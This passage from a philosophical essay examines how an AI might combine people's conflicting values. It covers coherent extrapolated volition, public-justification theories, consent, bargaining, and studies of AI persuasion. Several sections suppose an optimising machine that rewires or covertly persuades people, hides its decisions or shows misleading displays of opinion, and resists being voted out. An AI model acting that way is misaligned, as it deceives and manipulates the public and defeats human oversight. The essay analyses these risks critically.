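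The machine would give less weight to a wish if its prediction of that wish was uncertain, if the person's wishes contradicted one another, or if the person as they are now would struggle to understand it. It would also need less agreement to prevent something than to bring something about. Suppose people's distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive could follow. Yudkowsky thinks this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake but a good reason to stop them from destroying the cheesecakes they have.

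When extrapolated wishes conflict, the machine would consider how strong and clear they are as well as how many people hold them. Yudkowsky suggests that a strong, clear preference among 10 per cent of people might cancel out a weak, confused one among 60 per cent. If only numbers and strength mattered, the minority would have to feel six times as strongly as the majority. To check that, the machine would have to compare how strongly different people feel, and knowing more about the options they are choosing between does not make that comparison easier.

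Sometimes no shared wish emerges. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, uses the example of pizza. However long people reflected, nearly all of them would want a machine not to kill them, but they might never agree on toppings. The machine should therefore prevent the killing and leave the toppings alone. Each person can have a different pizza, but Hana and Gustav have to live with the same decision about the bar. If the machine leaves the bar alone, it stays open, as Hana wanted and Gustav feared. For choices that people have to share, Arbital suggests looking for an option that everyone likes. If there isn't one, the machine could look for options that please one person and that the other doesn't much mind, then toss a coin to decide who wins. This may well be fair, but the machine would then be following a view about fairness instead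 of a shared wish.

Giving weight to strong feelings would let a few people who care intensely about animals protect them from an indifferent majority. It could also give power to people with terrible wishes. A note added to Arbital in 2023, signed with Yudkowsky's initials, credits Thomas Cederborg with spotting this problem in one version of the design. In that version, people's extrapolated selves bargain, and if the bargaining fails, a lottery makes one of them dictator. Suppose 1 per cent of people really want to create a hell for everyone else, and that hell would be 100 times as bad as the best world would be good. For the other 99 per cent, the lottery is worth:

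0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

This is slightly worse than nothing, so they would do better to give the 1 per cent everything in return for safety. The note adds that coherent extrapolated volition was probably not a good thing for present-day humans to try to build.

Yudkowsky also accepts that the majority might turn out badly. If 80 per cent of people stayed selfish however much they reflected, they could exclude the other 20 per cent. The programmers could prevent this by giving the machine a list of rights, but Yudkowsky thinks this would impose their own morality on everyone. They could instead appoint a "Last Judge", a broad-minded person who looks at the predicted outcome and can only approve or stop it. The judge's task would be very hard, because trusting a feeling of horror could mean blocking an improvement, while dismissing it could mean approving an atrocity. Many Americans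 of 1800, for example, would have found the United States of 2000 appalling, partly because of changes that most people now count as progress.

Even if the machine worked perfectly, people might not like what it did. Yudkowsky doesn't want it to argue with them, because he thinks they should develop their own philosophies. People could therefore live under rules that they dislike but that their wiser selves would welcome.

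### Whether ideal advisers must agree

Philosophers suggested similar idealisations, such as ideal-adviser theories, long before anyone applied them to machines. These are desire theories on which a person's good is what their informed self would want for their actual self. Henry Sidgwick considered an early form in 1874, and John Rawls and Peter Railton later developed others. In a post on the forum LessWrong, crazy88 and a co-author point out that these theories try to define a person's good, whereas Yudkowsky's machine only has to estimate it. A theory that gives no clear answer in some cases fails as a definition but may still be useful for making estimates.

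The philosopher David Sobel's 1994 objections to such theories suggest that even one person's advisers might disagree. A fully informed Dora of twenty-five might recommend painting, while a fully informed Dora of sixty recommends medicine. He also argued that some lives can be judged only by living them, and that living one can spoil a person's judgement of another. The adviser might therefore have to live each life in turn, forget it before starting the next, and then remember them all at once, which could drive her mad. Or she might become so used to perfection that she thought the ordinary Dora would be better off dead.

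crazy88 and the co-author reply that the machine could simulate many versions of Dora and have them vote and make deals. This avoids the amnesia and gives the machine a way to reach a decision, but no member of Dora's parliament would have lived every life. Their votes could also go in a circle, as the votes of the three theories of welfare did.

Advisers on morality might have more reason to agree than advisers on one person's good. The philosopher Michael Smith argues that fully rational people must converge in what they want, because a rational desire is one that a person can justify to others. On this view, if two supposedly perfect reasoners have the same information but know that they want different things, neither can regard their own desire as justifiable to the other, so at least one of them isn't fully rational.

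Adler (2016) replies in *Aggregating Moral Preferences* that the ordinary idea of rationality doesn't clearly require this kind of justification. In one of Adler's examples, Sarah sets aside her own position in society and favours much higher taxes, because she values equality even when it substantially reduces total welfare. Asked why, she says that equality fits the deepest values she and her parents have always held. She could be consistent, well informed and impartial, and still know that someone from another family would answer differently. Adler doesn't think this refutes Smith, since rationality might turn out to require more than people realise, just as water turned out to be H₂O. But a designer can't assume convergence without an argument for it.

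If ideal advisers can disagree, someone has to decide how to combine their rankings. Adler applies conditions much like Arrow's but allows the final ranking to leave some pairs of options unranked. When there are at least three options and the advisers could have any combination of rankings, only one rule meets the conditions. Under that rule, one option counts as at least as good as another only if every adviser ranks it at least as high. If the advisers disagree about which of two options is better, then neither is better and the two are not equally good.

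This rule has no dictator, but it may rank few disputed policies. Adler finds it hard to believe that any ideal adviser would prefer the torture of more babies to the torture of fewer. It is much easier to believe that ideal advisers could rank physical injury, loss of liberty and suffering in any order, and those are roughly the harms that people weigh in a pandemic. If Gustav, Hana and Ivo kept their rankings of strict, mild and no rules after ideal reflection, they would not all agree on any pair, so the rule would leave all three options unranked.

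### Why more reflection could drive people apart

Forethought offers several reasons to doubt that people's present agreement would survive greater intelligence. People with very different views all value health, wealth and autonomy, but largely because these things help with almost any goal. A hedonist and a desire theorist would both cure Dora's illness, although neither thinks health is good in itself. As technology improved and the easy gains ran out, each would try to give her more of what they think is good in itself. The hedonist's ideal life for Dora might resemble unbroken bliss, with hardly any desires left, while the desire theorist would still help her paint. A more powerful machine could therefore make their disagreement matter more.

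Some of today's agreement also comes from social pressure. The Mormon Church once endorsed polygamy, but in 1890, after years of pressure from the American government, its president announced a revelation against the practice. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. If powerful technology made people less dependent on their neighbours' approval, such pressure might weaken.

Most people have done very little moral reflection, so small differences between their views could grow as they reflect more. Forethought compares them to walkers who have gone only ten metres from the same starting point. Two walkers whose paths differ by one degree are 17 centimetres apart at that stage, but nearly three kilometres apart after 160 kilometres. People might also choose AI advisers with different training, or alter their own minds, and so diverge much more sharply.

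The comparison assumes that nothing draws the walkers to the same place. Moral realists, who believe some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them, can say that the truth does. Walkers climbing towards the same summit from different villages get closer together as they go. Arbital makes a similar point about method, that two physicists who disagree about the mass of an electron can still agree on how to find out. A realist might also cite the abolition of slavery and the spread of equal rights as signs that people have begun to converge.

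Forethought gives this record little weight, partly because people would probably regard their own values as progress whichever values had won. Enslaved people and women could also campaign for themselves, which chickens cannot do. The essay accepts that convergence is more likely if realism is true. For instance, if anyone who had a good experience could somehow tell from it that it was good, very different beings might come to value the same experiences.

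But people might not act on the truth even if they found it. Someone buying a birthday present for a partner may suspect that after centuries of reflection they would rather spend the money on strangers, and still buy the present. If moral beliefs don't necessarily motivate people, everyone could agree on the truth and ignore it, and if they do, people might prefer not to find out. Realists can accept this, since they think a moral truth remains true even if nobody follows it, but that doesn't help a machine that is supposed to satisfy everyone.

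If realism is false, people have even less reason to reach the same view, since they would start from different intuitions and choose different ways to reflect. Even two classical utilitarians, who both want to maximise pleasure, would have to agree on which experiences were best, including kinds that nobody has yet had. Forethought concludes that wide convergence is unlikely whether or not realism is true. However, that conclusion is about agreement close enough to make the whole future nearly as good as possible. A drinks tax requires much less agreement, since people can settle on a cent per ounce without agreeing on the best possible experience.

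### What information and discussion do

Researchers have studied what happens when people learn and talk for a few minutes or days, though nobody can yet observe centuries of perfect reflection. In a deliberative poll, a method developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, organisers survey a random sample of the public before and after they read balanced briefings, discuss the issues in moderated groups and question experts. In 2019, one such event, America in One Room, brought together more than 500 voters for a long weekend. Fishkin and colleagues reported that participants' views on policy became considerably less polarised, compared with those of a control group, and that the two parties' supporters disliked each other less. A year later, participants still differed from the control group in how they voted.

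Deliberation doesn't reliably produce agreement. In a 2013 analysis of several deliberative polls, Christian List, Fishkin and two colleagues found that it did not generally increase agreement about what to do. It did move people's rankings closer to the pattern Duncan Black had described, in which the options lie along one line and majority preferences never form a cycle. Discussion could therefore help the town hold a meaningful vote on pandemic rules even if Gustav, Hana and Ivo still wanted different ones.

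The effect of discussion also depends on who takes part. In 2005, David Schkade, Sunstein and Reid Hastie organised small discussion groups in Boulder, a liberal city in Colorado, and in conservative Colorado Springs. Participants discussed climate change, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples with people from their own city. Members of each group came to agree more with one another, but the two cities moved further apart. If people choose AI advisers that share their outlook, as politicians tend to choose human ones, the advice may widen disagreement, as the Colorado discussions did, rather than narrow it, as America in One Room did.

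Conversations with AI can change people's minds. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI systems and people argued for positions on British policy. Elite debaters, including world champions, moved their partners by about 8 points on a 100-point scale, while the AI moved its partners by 13. Among people who had opposed the position, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI. The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much information it supplied. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI's replies to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it.

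Much of the effect of persuasive conversations with AI fades. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), between 36 and 42 per cent of the immediate change remained a month later. Changing people's opinions also doesn't necessarily change their behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that AI conversations affected both, but the strategies that changed attitudes most were not those that changed behaviour most. When people learned more, there were larger changes in their attitudes but not in their behaviour.

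The effects are also much smaller when the AI has to wait for an opening. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 American voters a general-purpose chatbot. For some, it secretly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. After eight weeks, their views had moved by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers vary), which is barely distinguishable from zero. A single open conversation moved another group by 0.36, about ten times as much. Support for a payment of $1,500 a month shifted by about 1 percentage point in the covert group and 21 in the open group. The covert method failed mainly because it had too few opportunities. Even after the researchers added features that encouraged people to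 discuss economics, 40 per cent of the covert group never had a conversation that mentioned basic income.

None of these AI experiments shows people converging on the truth, because the researchers decided in advance which way to push them. In Velez and colleagues' open conversations, opponents of basic income became 0.22 standard deviations more favourable to it, and supporters became 0.42 standard deviations less favourable. The two sides moved closer together only because each heard the case against its own view. If the chatbot had argued for each person's existing view, the two sides might have moved further apart.

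### Satisfying people by changing them

A machine that can change people's minds has an easier way to satisfy everyone. In the yard example, it could persuade Ana and Chloe to love playgrounds. If they came to value the playground at 10 points each, as Ben does, the total would rise from 22 to 30 and all three would get their first choice. They could all sincerely accept the outcome, and perhaps the procedure too, although Ana would still have the noise she used to hate.

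Muehlhauser and Helm argue that a machine built to maximise satisfied desires would probably change what people want. One person's wishes often conflict with another's, and many people's wishes contradict themselves, so a world that satisfied all of them would be difficult or impossible to build. It might be easier to rewire everybody's brain so that they wanted only to lie quietly on the ground. Muehlhauser and Helm quote a warning from the philosopher David Chalmers against a machine that fulfils people's values by changing them.

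Hedonists have little reason to object if Ana really enjoys the playground. An objective list theorist could say that she has lost some autonomy, though other goods might make up for it. A desire theorist has to decide whether Ana's earlier desires count or her present ones. One cautious rule would allow a change only if the person is better off by both their old and new standards. This would rule out the playground, because Ana used to prefer the vacant yard. But it would also rule out some changes that most people would welcome. A man who loses his prejudice against his neighbours and pays to help them may be worse off by his old standards.

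The covert chatbot experiment suggests that secretly changing people's minds through ordinary conversation is harder than many feared. But an optimising machine might have more opportunities. The researchers told their chatbot to mention basic income at most once in a relevant session, and only where it fitted. A machine that controlled people's news, entertainment and search results would not have to wait for them to bring up the economy. It could also start the argument openly, which worked far better.

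### When agreement counts

Openness alone doesn't separate persuasion from manipulation. A mother who makes her son feel guilty for moving abroad may be manipulating him even if he sees what she is doing. Sunstein considers influence manipulative when it doesn't sufficiently engage a person's capacity to reflect. The philosopher Robert Noggle places the fault in the manipulator, who tries to get someone to believe, want or feel something the manipulator thinks they shouldn't.

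Both accounts are awkward to apply to a machine. A chatbot that supplies 294 words of argument in a second gives people something to reflect on, but nobody can check so many claims as they arrive, and true claims can mislead if the machine leaves out other relevant facts. Noggle's account depends on what the manipulator believes, which may be unclear for a machine or may depend on whoever wrote its instructions. An easier test is whether the same method would work about as well for the opposite conclusion, in which case it fails. A sound proof passes this test because nobody can soundly prove the opposite. The conversations about basic income failed it because they moved people in both directions.

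Consent to the method also matters. Muehlhauser and Helm give the example of Mary, who wants cake but wishes she didn't. If she asks a machine to help her lose the craving, the change follows from something she already wanted. Ana never asked to enjoy the noise of a playground. She would have to agree to the change beforehand, because the machine would have shaped any answer she gave afterwards. She can't approve a new opinion before hearing the argument for it, but she can agree to hear the argument and insist on hearing the other side and being free to leave.

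Whether agreement counts also depends on its purpose. If the machine only needs people to stop objecting, it hardly matters how they came to agree. If their agreement is meant to give the machine permission, they must have been able to refuse. If it is meant to show that the machine has found the right answer, they must have reached it at least partly independently. When a billion people take advice from the same system and come to the same view, their agreement adds little evidence beyond the system's own advice. Agreement among people whose advisers came from rival makers and had different training would be much stronger evidence, but Forethought expects people's views to diverge most under those conditions.

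## What people can accept while they disagree

People often accept decisions they think are wrong. A footballer who is sure the referee has misjudged a penalty usually plays on, because there could be no match without a referee. Hana may vote against closing her bar, lose the vote and close it anyway. People also reject decisions they agree with. Hana might agree that bars should close this week and still be furious if a police chief with no authority over bars boarded up her door.

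Accepting a decision is different from having good reason to accept it. A frightened population may put up with a dictator, and a sore loser may reject a fair election. An optimising machine would need people's cooperation for its plans to work, but cooperation alone wouldn't give it a right to rule them. In a 2020 essay for Ethics & International Affairs, Christian Barry and Seth Lazar wrote that it was sensible for anti-lockdown protesters to ask how a government could justify the burdens it was forcing on them, and that they deserved a reasoned answer.

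### Rawls and reasons that people share

John Rawls, whose concern for the worst-off person lies behind one of the rules for combining welfare, later wrote about how people who disagree deeply can live under the same laws. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he argued that intelligent people of good will who think freely will go on disagreeing about religion, morality and how to live, because the evidence is complicated, people weigh it differently, and their experience of life affects their judgement. He concluded that a state should not base its use of force on one disputed view of the good life, even if that view is true.

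The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification* describes two stages in Rawls's alternative. Citizens first settle basic political principles using only reasons they can share, such as everyone's interest in equal freedom. Each then checks whether those principles fit their own religion or philosophy. If they do, the result is an overlapping consensus. For example, a Christian may support freedom of conscience because forced faith is worthless, and a utilitarian because persecution makes people miserable. Rawls thought such a consensus would last longer than a truce, which either side might break once it became strong enough.

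Rawls applied this standard to constitutions and basic questions of justice, so a drinks tax could be decided by an ordinary vote if the constitution met the standard. The philosopher Jonathan Quong applies it to ordinary laws as well. On his view, a drinks tax meant to punish gluttony as a sin would fail, while one meant to prevent tooth decay in children would have a much better chance.

A lockdown restricts movement, assembly and worship, so it comes closer to the questions Rawls had in mind. His standard excludes some bad reasons for a lockdown, but it leaves two good reasons that conflict, saving lives and protecting liberty, because everyone can share both aims. Rawls accepted that citizens would often weigh such reasons differently. In his view, they can still treat a law they voted against as legitimate if the constitution is fair and the majority sincerely relied on reasons everyone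 can share.

### Scanlon and the strongest complaint

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon judges an action by whether anyone could reasonably reject the principle behind it. He compares individuals' objections one at a time instead of adding them up. In his best-known example, equipment has fallen on a technician at a television station during a World Cup match and is giving him painful electric shocks. His colleagues can free him only by stopping the broadcast for fifteen minutes. A machine that added up enjoyment would leave him there if enough people were watching. Scanlon would stop the broadcast, because no single viewer has an objection nearly as strong as the technician's.

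Emil objects to the drinks tax because he has to pay 18 cents more for a can. Someone who loses a foot to diabetes suffers a much greater harm, but this person chose to drink the cola, and Scanlon holds that people have a weaker complaint about a harm if they had a good opportunity to avoid it. A child whose teeth have rotted therefore has a stronger complaint than an adult who knew the risks. The test favours measures that mainly protect children, and it gives less support to a tax meant to protect well-informed adults from themselves.

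Gustav's death would be worse than the loss of Hana's bar, but nobody knows beforehand who will die. In the imaginary country of 100 million people, the lockdown prevents 100,000 deaths, so it reduces the average person's risk of dying by 1 in 1,000. If we consider the complaints of the people who would actually die, the lockdown would be right even if it saved only one of them. But if we compare the risks people face in advance, the average person's complaint might be weaker than Hana's, because she is almost certain to lose her income. Philosophers who accept Scanlon's test disagree about which of these complaints to use.

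Bognar (2024), in *Trading Off Lives and Livelihoods*, argues against using the test for lockdowns. Most supporters of the test allow some adding up of harms to different people, if the harms are serious enough to be relevant. Bognar argues that in some cases they must either let many small harms outweigh a few grave ones, as cost-benefit analysis does, or ignore substantial harms to many people to spare a few people slightly worse ones. He also thinks the test favours severe restrictions because it puts lives before livelihoods, and that it tends to neglect public health officials' usual presumption in favour of liberty.

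These are good reasons not to use the test to decide how strict a lockdown should be. The test is more helpful for improving a policy, because it draws attention to who has the strongest complaint and what would weaken that complaint. Hana, for example, would have much less to complain about if the government replaced her income.

### Gaus and different reasons for the same rule

Gerald Gaus thought people could accept the same law without having any reasons in common. If one person swaps apples for another's bananas, both have good reason to trade, but their reasons differ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a convergence view. On this view, a law is acceptable only if every member of the public has sufficient reason to endorse it. Even a religious reason counts, as long as others can see why it is a reason for the believer. A Methodist could support the drinks tax out of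 a belief in temperance, a dentist to reduce tooth decay and a teacher because the money goes to schools.

But the same standard lets a single objector with a good enough reason block a law. Gaus asked whether each person had reason to prefer a rule to having no rule on the matter. A thoughtful libertarian would rather have no drinks tax than any version of it, so the tax fails this test. Gaus recognised that his view favours limited government.

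Whether everyone has reason to accept a lockdown depends on the virus. Ivo, who thought mild rules pointless, would most like no rules, so if his objection is a good one, it blocks both strict and mild rules. But suppose a new virus kills a third of the people it infects. Gustav, Hana and Ivo might then all prefer both strict and mild rules to none, while still disagreeing about which are better. Gaus would call both sets of rules eligible. A vote could settle the choice, and whoever lost would still have reason to accept the result.

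Rawls, Scanlon and Gaus all ask what people have reason to accept, which may differ from what they say they accept. Without this kind of distinction, a bully could veto any law against bullying. But a machine could use the same distinction to claim that Ivo would welcome the lockdown if he reasoned properly. Jürgen Habermas distinguished a justification that someone works out alone from one offered to the people affected, who can answer back. A machine could try to combine the two by simulating the public's objections, but *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) cites recent evidence that such simulations still fall short on disputed ethical questions. Even if a machine simulated Ivo's reply perfectly, he would not have had the chance to give it himself.

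### Giving everyone a veto

The simplest way to avoid imposing a decision on anyone is to require everyone's actual consent. In 1896 the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell argued that parliaments should approve public spending and the taxes to pay for it together, by a nearly unanimous vote. Suppose Gustav, Hana and Ivo live in the same building and could install an air filter for €900.

| | Value of the filter | Equal shares of the cost | Adjusted shares | Gain with adjusted shares |
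|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gustav | €600 | €300 | €450 | €150 |
| Hana | €400 | €300 | €300 | €100 |
| Ivo | €200 | €300 | €150 | €50 |
| Total | €1,200 | €900 | €900 | €300 |

If they split the cost equally, Ivo loses €100 and votes no, but with the adjusted shares all three gain. Whenever a project is worth more to people together than it costs, some division of the cost will benefit everybody. If it is worth less, no division will. A unanimous vote therefore shows that a project is worthwhile without anyone comparing Gustav's welfare with Ivo's, a comparison that an optimising machine has great difficulty making.

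In practice, Ivo might notice how much Gustav wants the filter and refuse to pay anything. Gustav might pretend to want it less. If each of them holds out for most of the €300 gain, the building gets no filter. Unanimous agreement is harder in larger groups. If each person has a 99 per cent chance of agreeing to a fair proposal, 100 people will all agree 37 per cent of the time, and 1,000 people about once in 23,000 attempts. Negotiation also takes time, and if infections double every three days, a town that negotiates for three weeks will have 128 times as many by the end.

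Like the Pareto test, requiring unanimity protects whatever people already have, however they got it. When the British Parliament abolished slavery in most of its colonies in 1833, it set aside £20 million for the slave owners and nothing for the people they had enslaved. Wicksell himself saw that taxation can be just only if property is already justly distributed.

James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock built on Wicksell's idea in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). Requiring a larger majority lowers people's risk of being harmed by others' decisions, but it also means they spend more time and effort reaching decisions. The best rule minimises the total burden of harm and effort, and for most everyday decisions it requires less than unanimity. Buchanan and Tullock wanted unanimity mainly for choosing a constitution, when people can't predict which side they will be on in later disputes. Hana could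 agree in advance that a majority may close bars quickly in an epidemic, since she doesn't yet know whether she will own a bar or have weak lungs.

This explains how someone could consent to a system and still hate some of its results. But no population has ever unanimously approved its constitution. And people can often make a good guess about their future interests, as Gustav can because he has had weak lungs for years.

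### Compensation that nobody has to pay

In 1939 the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed a test that gives nobody a veto. A change passes if the winners gain enough to compensate the losers and still be better off, even if they never pay them. The drinks tax passes because everyone else gains 26 cents a week more than Emil loses.

Actual compensation is harder to arrange. If the government returned exactly what each person paid, the tax would no longer discourage anyone from drinking cola. It could instead give everyone 80 cents a week, the amount Emil pays, but someone who still drank 200 ounces a week would pay 120 cents more than he got back. Telling him that other people could have paid him the difference gives him no reason to accept the tax.

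The test may also support whichever arrangement is already in place. Suppose Gustav would pay up to €20,000, his entire savings, to have Hana's bar closed for the winter, but Hana would want €30,000 to close it. Closing the bar fails the test. If the bar were already closed, Gustav would want €100,000 to accept the extra danger of reopening it, and Hana would pay at most €30,000, so reopening it would fail too. Gustav's wish to stay safe is the same in both cases, but his savings limit what he can offer and not what he can ask for.

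Money can replace a bar's lost takings, and during the pandemic many governments paid part of the wages of people who could not work. But it can't give someone another chance to sit with a dying parent, or give back the time a six-year-old missed at school with friends. It can't compensate the dead. Some people also object to being ordered about, regardless of what else they lose, and an offer of money may insult them further, as Raz would expect. The more of a policy's harm consists of such losses, the less it means to say that the winners could compensate the losers.

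### Whether fair procedures win over the losers

Many political scientists have assumed that a fair procedure can win "losers' consent", people's willingness to recognise a decision as legitimate when it goes against them. Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues (2016), in *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance*, tested this in 27 Swedish experiments, mostly with high school students. They varied who made a decision and how, and whether people got the result they wanted. Getting the preferred result affected acceptance about twice as much as the procedure did. In one experiment with adults, on banning religious symbols in schools, getting the preferred result had four times the effect of holding a referendum instead of leaving the decision to experts. Whether experts or elected politicians decided rarely made any difference.

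A survey of 1,777 people in Luxembourg had similar results. In 2022, the government asked a citizens' assembly of 100 randomly selected people to recommend climate policies, and they proposed higher carbon taxes and lower speed limits, among other things. *When climate assemblies call for stringent climate mitigation policies* (Paulis, Pilet and colleagues, 2025) found that the public's acceptance of five such proposals averaged only 4 out of 10 and depended mainly on whether people agreed with them. Among people who disagreed, those who thought well of citizens' assemblies were more willing to accept the proposals. The survey was not an experiment, so it can't rule out that people who like assemblies are more accommodating in general.

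Taking part in a decision may matter more than hearing afterwards how it was made. The National Civic League's *Why Even the “Losers” Embraced the Outcome* summarises a study by André Blais and colleagues of a 2023 assembly of about 100 people, whose members largely accepted the results of votes they had lost. A machine could not easily give millions of people that experience, but it might reproduce part of it.

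Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, tested whether hearing about other people's experiences could help 181 Americans accept decisions they disagreed with. Participants voted on three proposals, such as a minimum wage of $30 an hour, and every decision went against them. Some first explored a display that arranged other people by their predicted support for the proposal and let participants hear them describe their experiences. Among participants whom an AI had not interviewed beforehand, seeing the display raised trust in the decision by 0.71 standard deviations. It raised willingness to comply by about half as much, a result that could more easily be due to chance. Their views on the policies hardly changed.

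An AI had also interviewed about half the participants for 45 minutes about their lives and opinions. They felt more heard, but the display raised their trust by only about 0.18 standard deviations. Fulay and colleagues suggest that these people felt more invested in the process and so took losing the vote harder. One participant said that if the vote went her way, "they must have listened", and that if it didn't, she would not feel heard.

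To make everyone lose, the researchers chose which profiles to show, so that the apparent balance of opinion always matched the decision. Supporters of a higher minimum wage saw mostly opponents, and vice versa. This was a sensible way to study losing, but it means that a misleading picture of public opinion made people trust a decision nobody had really made. Higher trust is therefore poor evidence that a procedure is fair.

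People also become less willing to accept decisions when they lose repeatedly. *Effect of accumulated losses on perceptions of legitimacy* describes an experiment with 2,146 people in Ireland, who learned that they had won or lost in up to three referendums. Each further loss reduced their acceptance of the decision, and three losses made the whole political system seem less legitimate. A machine with a fixed measure of welfare could cause the same problem, because someone whose values count for little on that measure may lose every time.

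### Decisions made by algorithms

People's reactions to AI in government depend heavily on what they hear about it. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, had roughly 1,200 people in the United Kingdom read short descriptions of how officials handle taxes, welfare benefits and bail, or of how AI could do so. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, their trust in government and their sense of losing control.

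| What people read | What they reported |
|---|---|
| Officials do the work | Trust 3.21; loss of control 4.14 |
| AI does routine work, with benefits | Trust 3.71; loss of control about 4.5 |
| The same benefits, plus one risk | Trust below 3.21; loss of control about 5.4 |

The risk was that the government would become dependent on AI, that people could not effectively challenge its decisions, or that nobody could see how it reached them. Each risk had much the same effect, and about two-thirds of the people who read about one wanted the state to use less AI. The comparison was somewhat unfair to AI, because the description of officials included no similar warning about human error or bias. But even people who read only about the benefits felt less in control, although they trusted the government more. A machine could therefore govern well enough to gain people's trust and still leave them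 feeling powerless.

People are more comfortable with AI as an adviser than as a decision-maker. In a German experiment described in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), participants considered AI more legitimate when it supported human officials, and consistently considered fully automatic decisions illegitimate. According to *What Do People Want From Algorithms?* (2025), people find government algorithms more acceptable when they get notice of a decision, an explanation and a hearing, and when a human supervises. A right of appeal may do little by itself. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* reports that telling people they could appeal to a human about an AI's decision on welfare benefits raised trust slightly and barely changed attitudes to the system.

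All these studies concern AI that applies rules made by others, mostly in hypothetical cases. An optimising machine would also choose the rules. People's attitudes could soften as they get used to AI, but for now it would be unwise to assume they would accept such a machine just because it produced good results.

### Gabriel's case for fair principles

Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, brought Rawls's argument to AI in 2020. Gabriel argued that even if someone discovered the true moral theory, evidence and reason alone would not persuade everyone. An AI system built on that theory would therefore impose its values on those who still disagreed. He concluded that the main task is to find principles for AI that come from a fair process and that people with different moral beliefs can endorse on reflection.

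Gabriel considered three ways to find principles that people can accept while they disagree. One is to look for an overlapping consensus, perhaps on human rights, which people defend from many religious and philosophical traditions. People widely agree on rights that forbid certain harms, but these offer little guidance about which goals to pursue. Rights to food, health care and education offer more guidance but have less support. Neither kind determines the best rate for a drinks tax. In a pandemic, people can cite human rights to argue for protecting life or for allowing free movement.

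Gabriel's second method borrows Rawls's "veil of ignorance", in which people imagine choosing principles without knowing their own moral beliefs or their place in society. Gabriel thinks they would want AI to be safe, would probably want humans to keep some control over it, and might insist that it benefit the worst-off. But Harsanyi used a very similar thought experiment to argue for maximising average welfare. A defender of the optimising machine could therefore claim that people behind the veil would choose it. The disagreement would then be about how much risk those people would take.

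The remaining method combines people's views by a fair voting rule, so the theorems about aggregation apply again. None of the three methods removes disagreement, because people also disagree about what is fair. But Gabriel's approach requires less agreement than an optimising machine does. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) similarly argues that people will find it far easier to agree on norms and principles than on a way to rank all possible consequences. In New Zealand, for instance, people who disagree about the Auckland lockdown could still agree that ministers should publish the advice behind such decisions.

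### The optimiser's two replies

A supporter of the optimising machine could say that it already takes all this into account. If people resent having decisions imposed on them, the resentment lowers their welfare, and the machine subtracts that loss. In the yard example, the playground scored 22 and the garden 20. If anger at being overruled would lower Ana's welfare by 3 points, the playground's score drops to 19 and the machine builds the garden instead.

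This would make the machine more considerate, but it would also reward anger. If Ana were patient and shrugged off her disappointment, the machine would choose the playground. Everyone would have reason to seem as angry as possible, and people who had given up hope of being heard would count for least. The machine would also have to count a bigot's resentment at seeing his neighbours treated as equals.

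The machine could also reduce resentment by concealing its decisions or showing Ana a misleading display of her neighbours' opinions. If she then felt no resentment, the machine would have none to subtract from collective welfare. But her objection to being overruled without a say is about more than her own distress, since she could make the same objection on behalf of someone who did not mind.

A more sophisticated machine might conclude that people do best when they govern themselves, and leave most decisions to them. That would answer many objections, but only while the machine's calculations supported it. If they changed, the machine could take back people's vote, just as parents who let their child choose dinner can take back that choice.

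The other reply is that no government satisfies everyone either. This is true, and anyone who rejects the machine because some people would object to it should reject every existing state too. Germany's parliament passed the drinks tax with a budget that 260 members voted against. Many people live under rulers they cannot vote out, and even democracies often ignore minorities and give way to well-organised interests. Someone who lives under a cruel dictator might reasonably prefer a benevolent machine.

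The machine compares less well with a working democracy, where the losing side can campaign, go to court and try again at the next election. Voters in New Zealand replaced the government that had locked down Auckland, and a commission questioned its decisions in public. Countries also try different policies, so one country's mistake need not be repeated everywhere, and people can learn from the results. A single machine acting for the whole world would remove that safeguard, along with the chance to move to a country with different policies.

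The machine's designers could let people vote it out of office. But a machine that always chose the option with the highest welfare score would have reason to resist dismissal whenever it expected its successor to do worse. To be as easy to remove as an elected government, it would have to step down even when it calculated that staying would score higher.

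## Machines that look for agreement instead of an optimum

Designers who give up on finding the best outcome for everybody could still build machines for people who disagree. These machines might propose deals, draft statements that opposing sides could sign, leave choices to the people affected, or set out several views without picking one. Researchers have proposed all of these approaches and tested some with real groups.

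### Bargaining

Suppose the bar owners in Hana's town are negotiating with residents, such as Gustav, for whom an infection would be dangerous. The bars are shut and will stay shut if the talks fail. Under each proposed deal, the bars would open for some hours and the owners would pay for grocery deliveries and air filters for the residents. The table shows how much each group would gain from each deal, compared with no deal.

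| Package | Owners | Residents | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long hours, small payment | 5 | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| Medium hours, medium payment | 3 | 3 | 6 | **9** |
| Short hours, large payment | 1 | 6 | **7** | 6 |

A machine that adds up the gains chooses short hours. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed multiplying the gains instead, and this rule chooses medium hours. The product is small whenever either gain is small, so the rule tends to favour packages that give both groups a reasonable share.

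Nash based his choice of multiplication on a proof that it is the only rule that meets four conditions, not on a concern for equality. It never picks a deal if another would be better for one party and no worse for the other. It treats the parties alike if their positions are alike. Its choice stays the same if an option it did not pick is removed, or if the units for either party's gains change.

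The condition about units is the most useful one here. Suppose each of the residents' points is worth only half as much as one of the owners'. The sums become 5.5, 4.5 and 4, so a machine that adds would switch from short hours to long ones. The products all halve, so medium hours still have the highest product. A bargaining machine therefore doesn't need the comparisons of welfare between people that cause so much trouble for a machine that adds.

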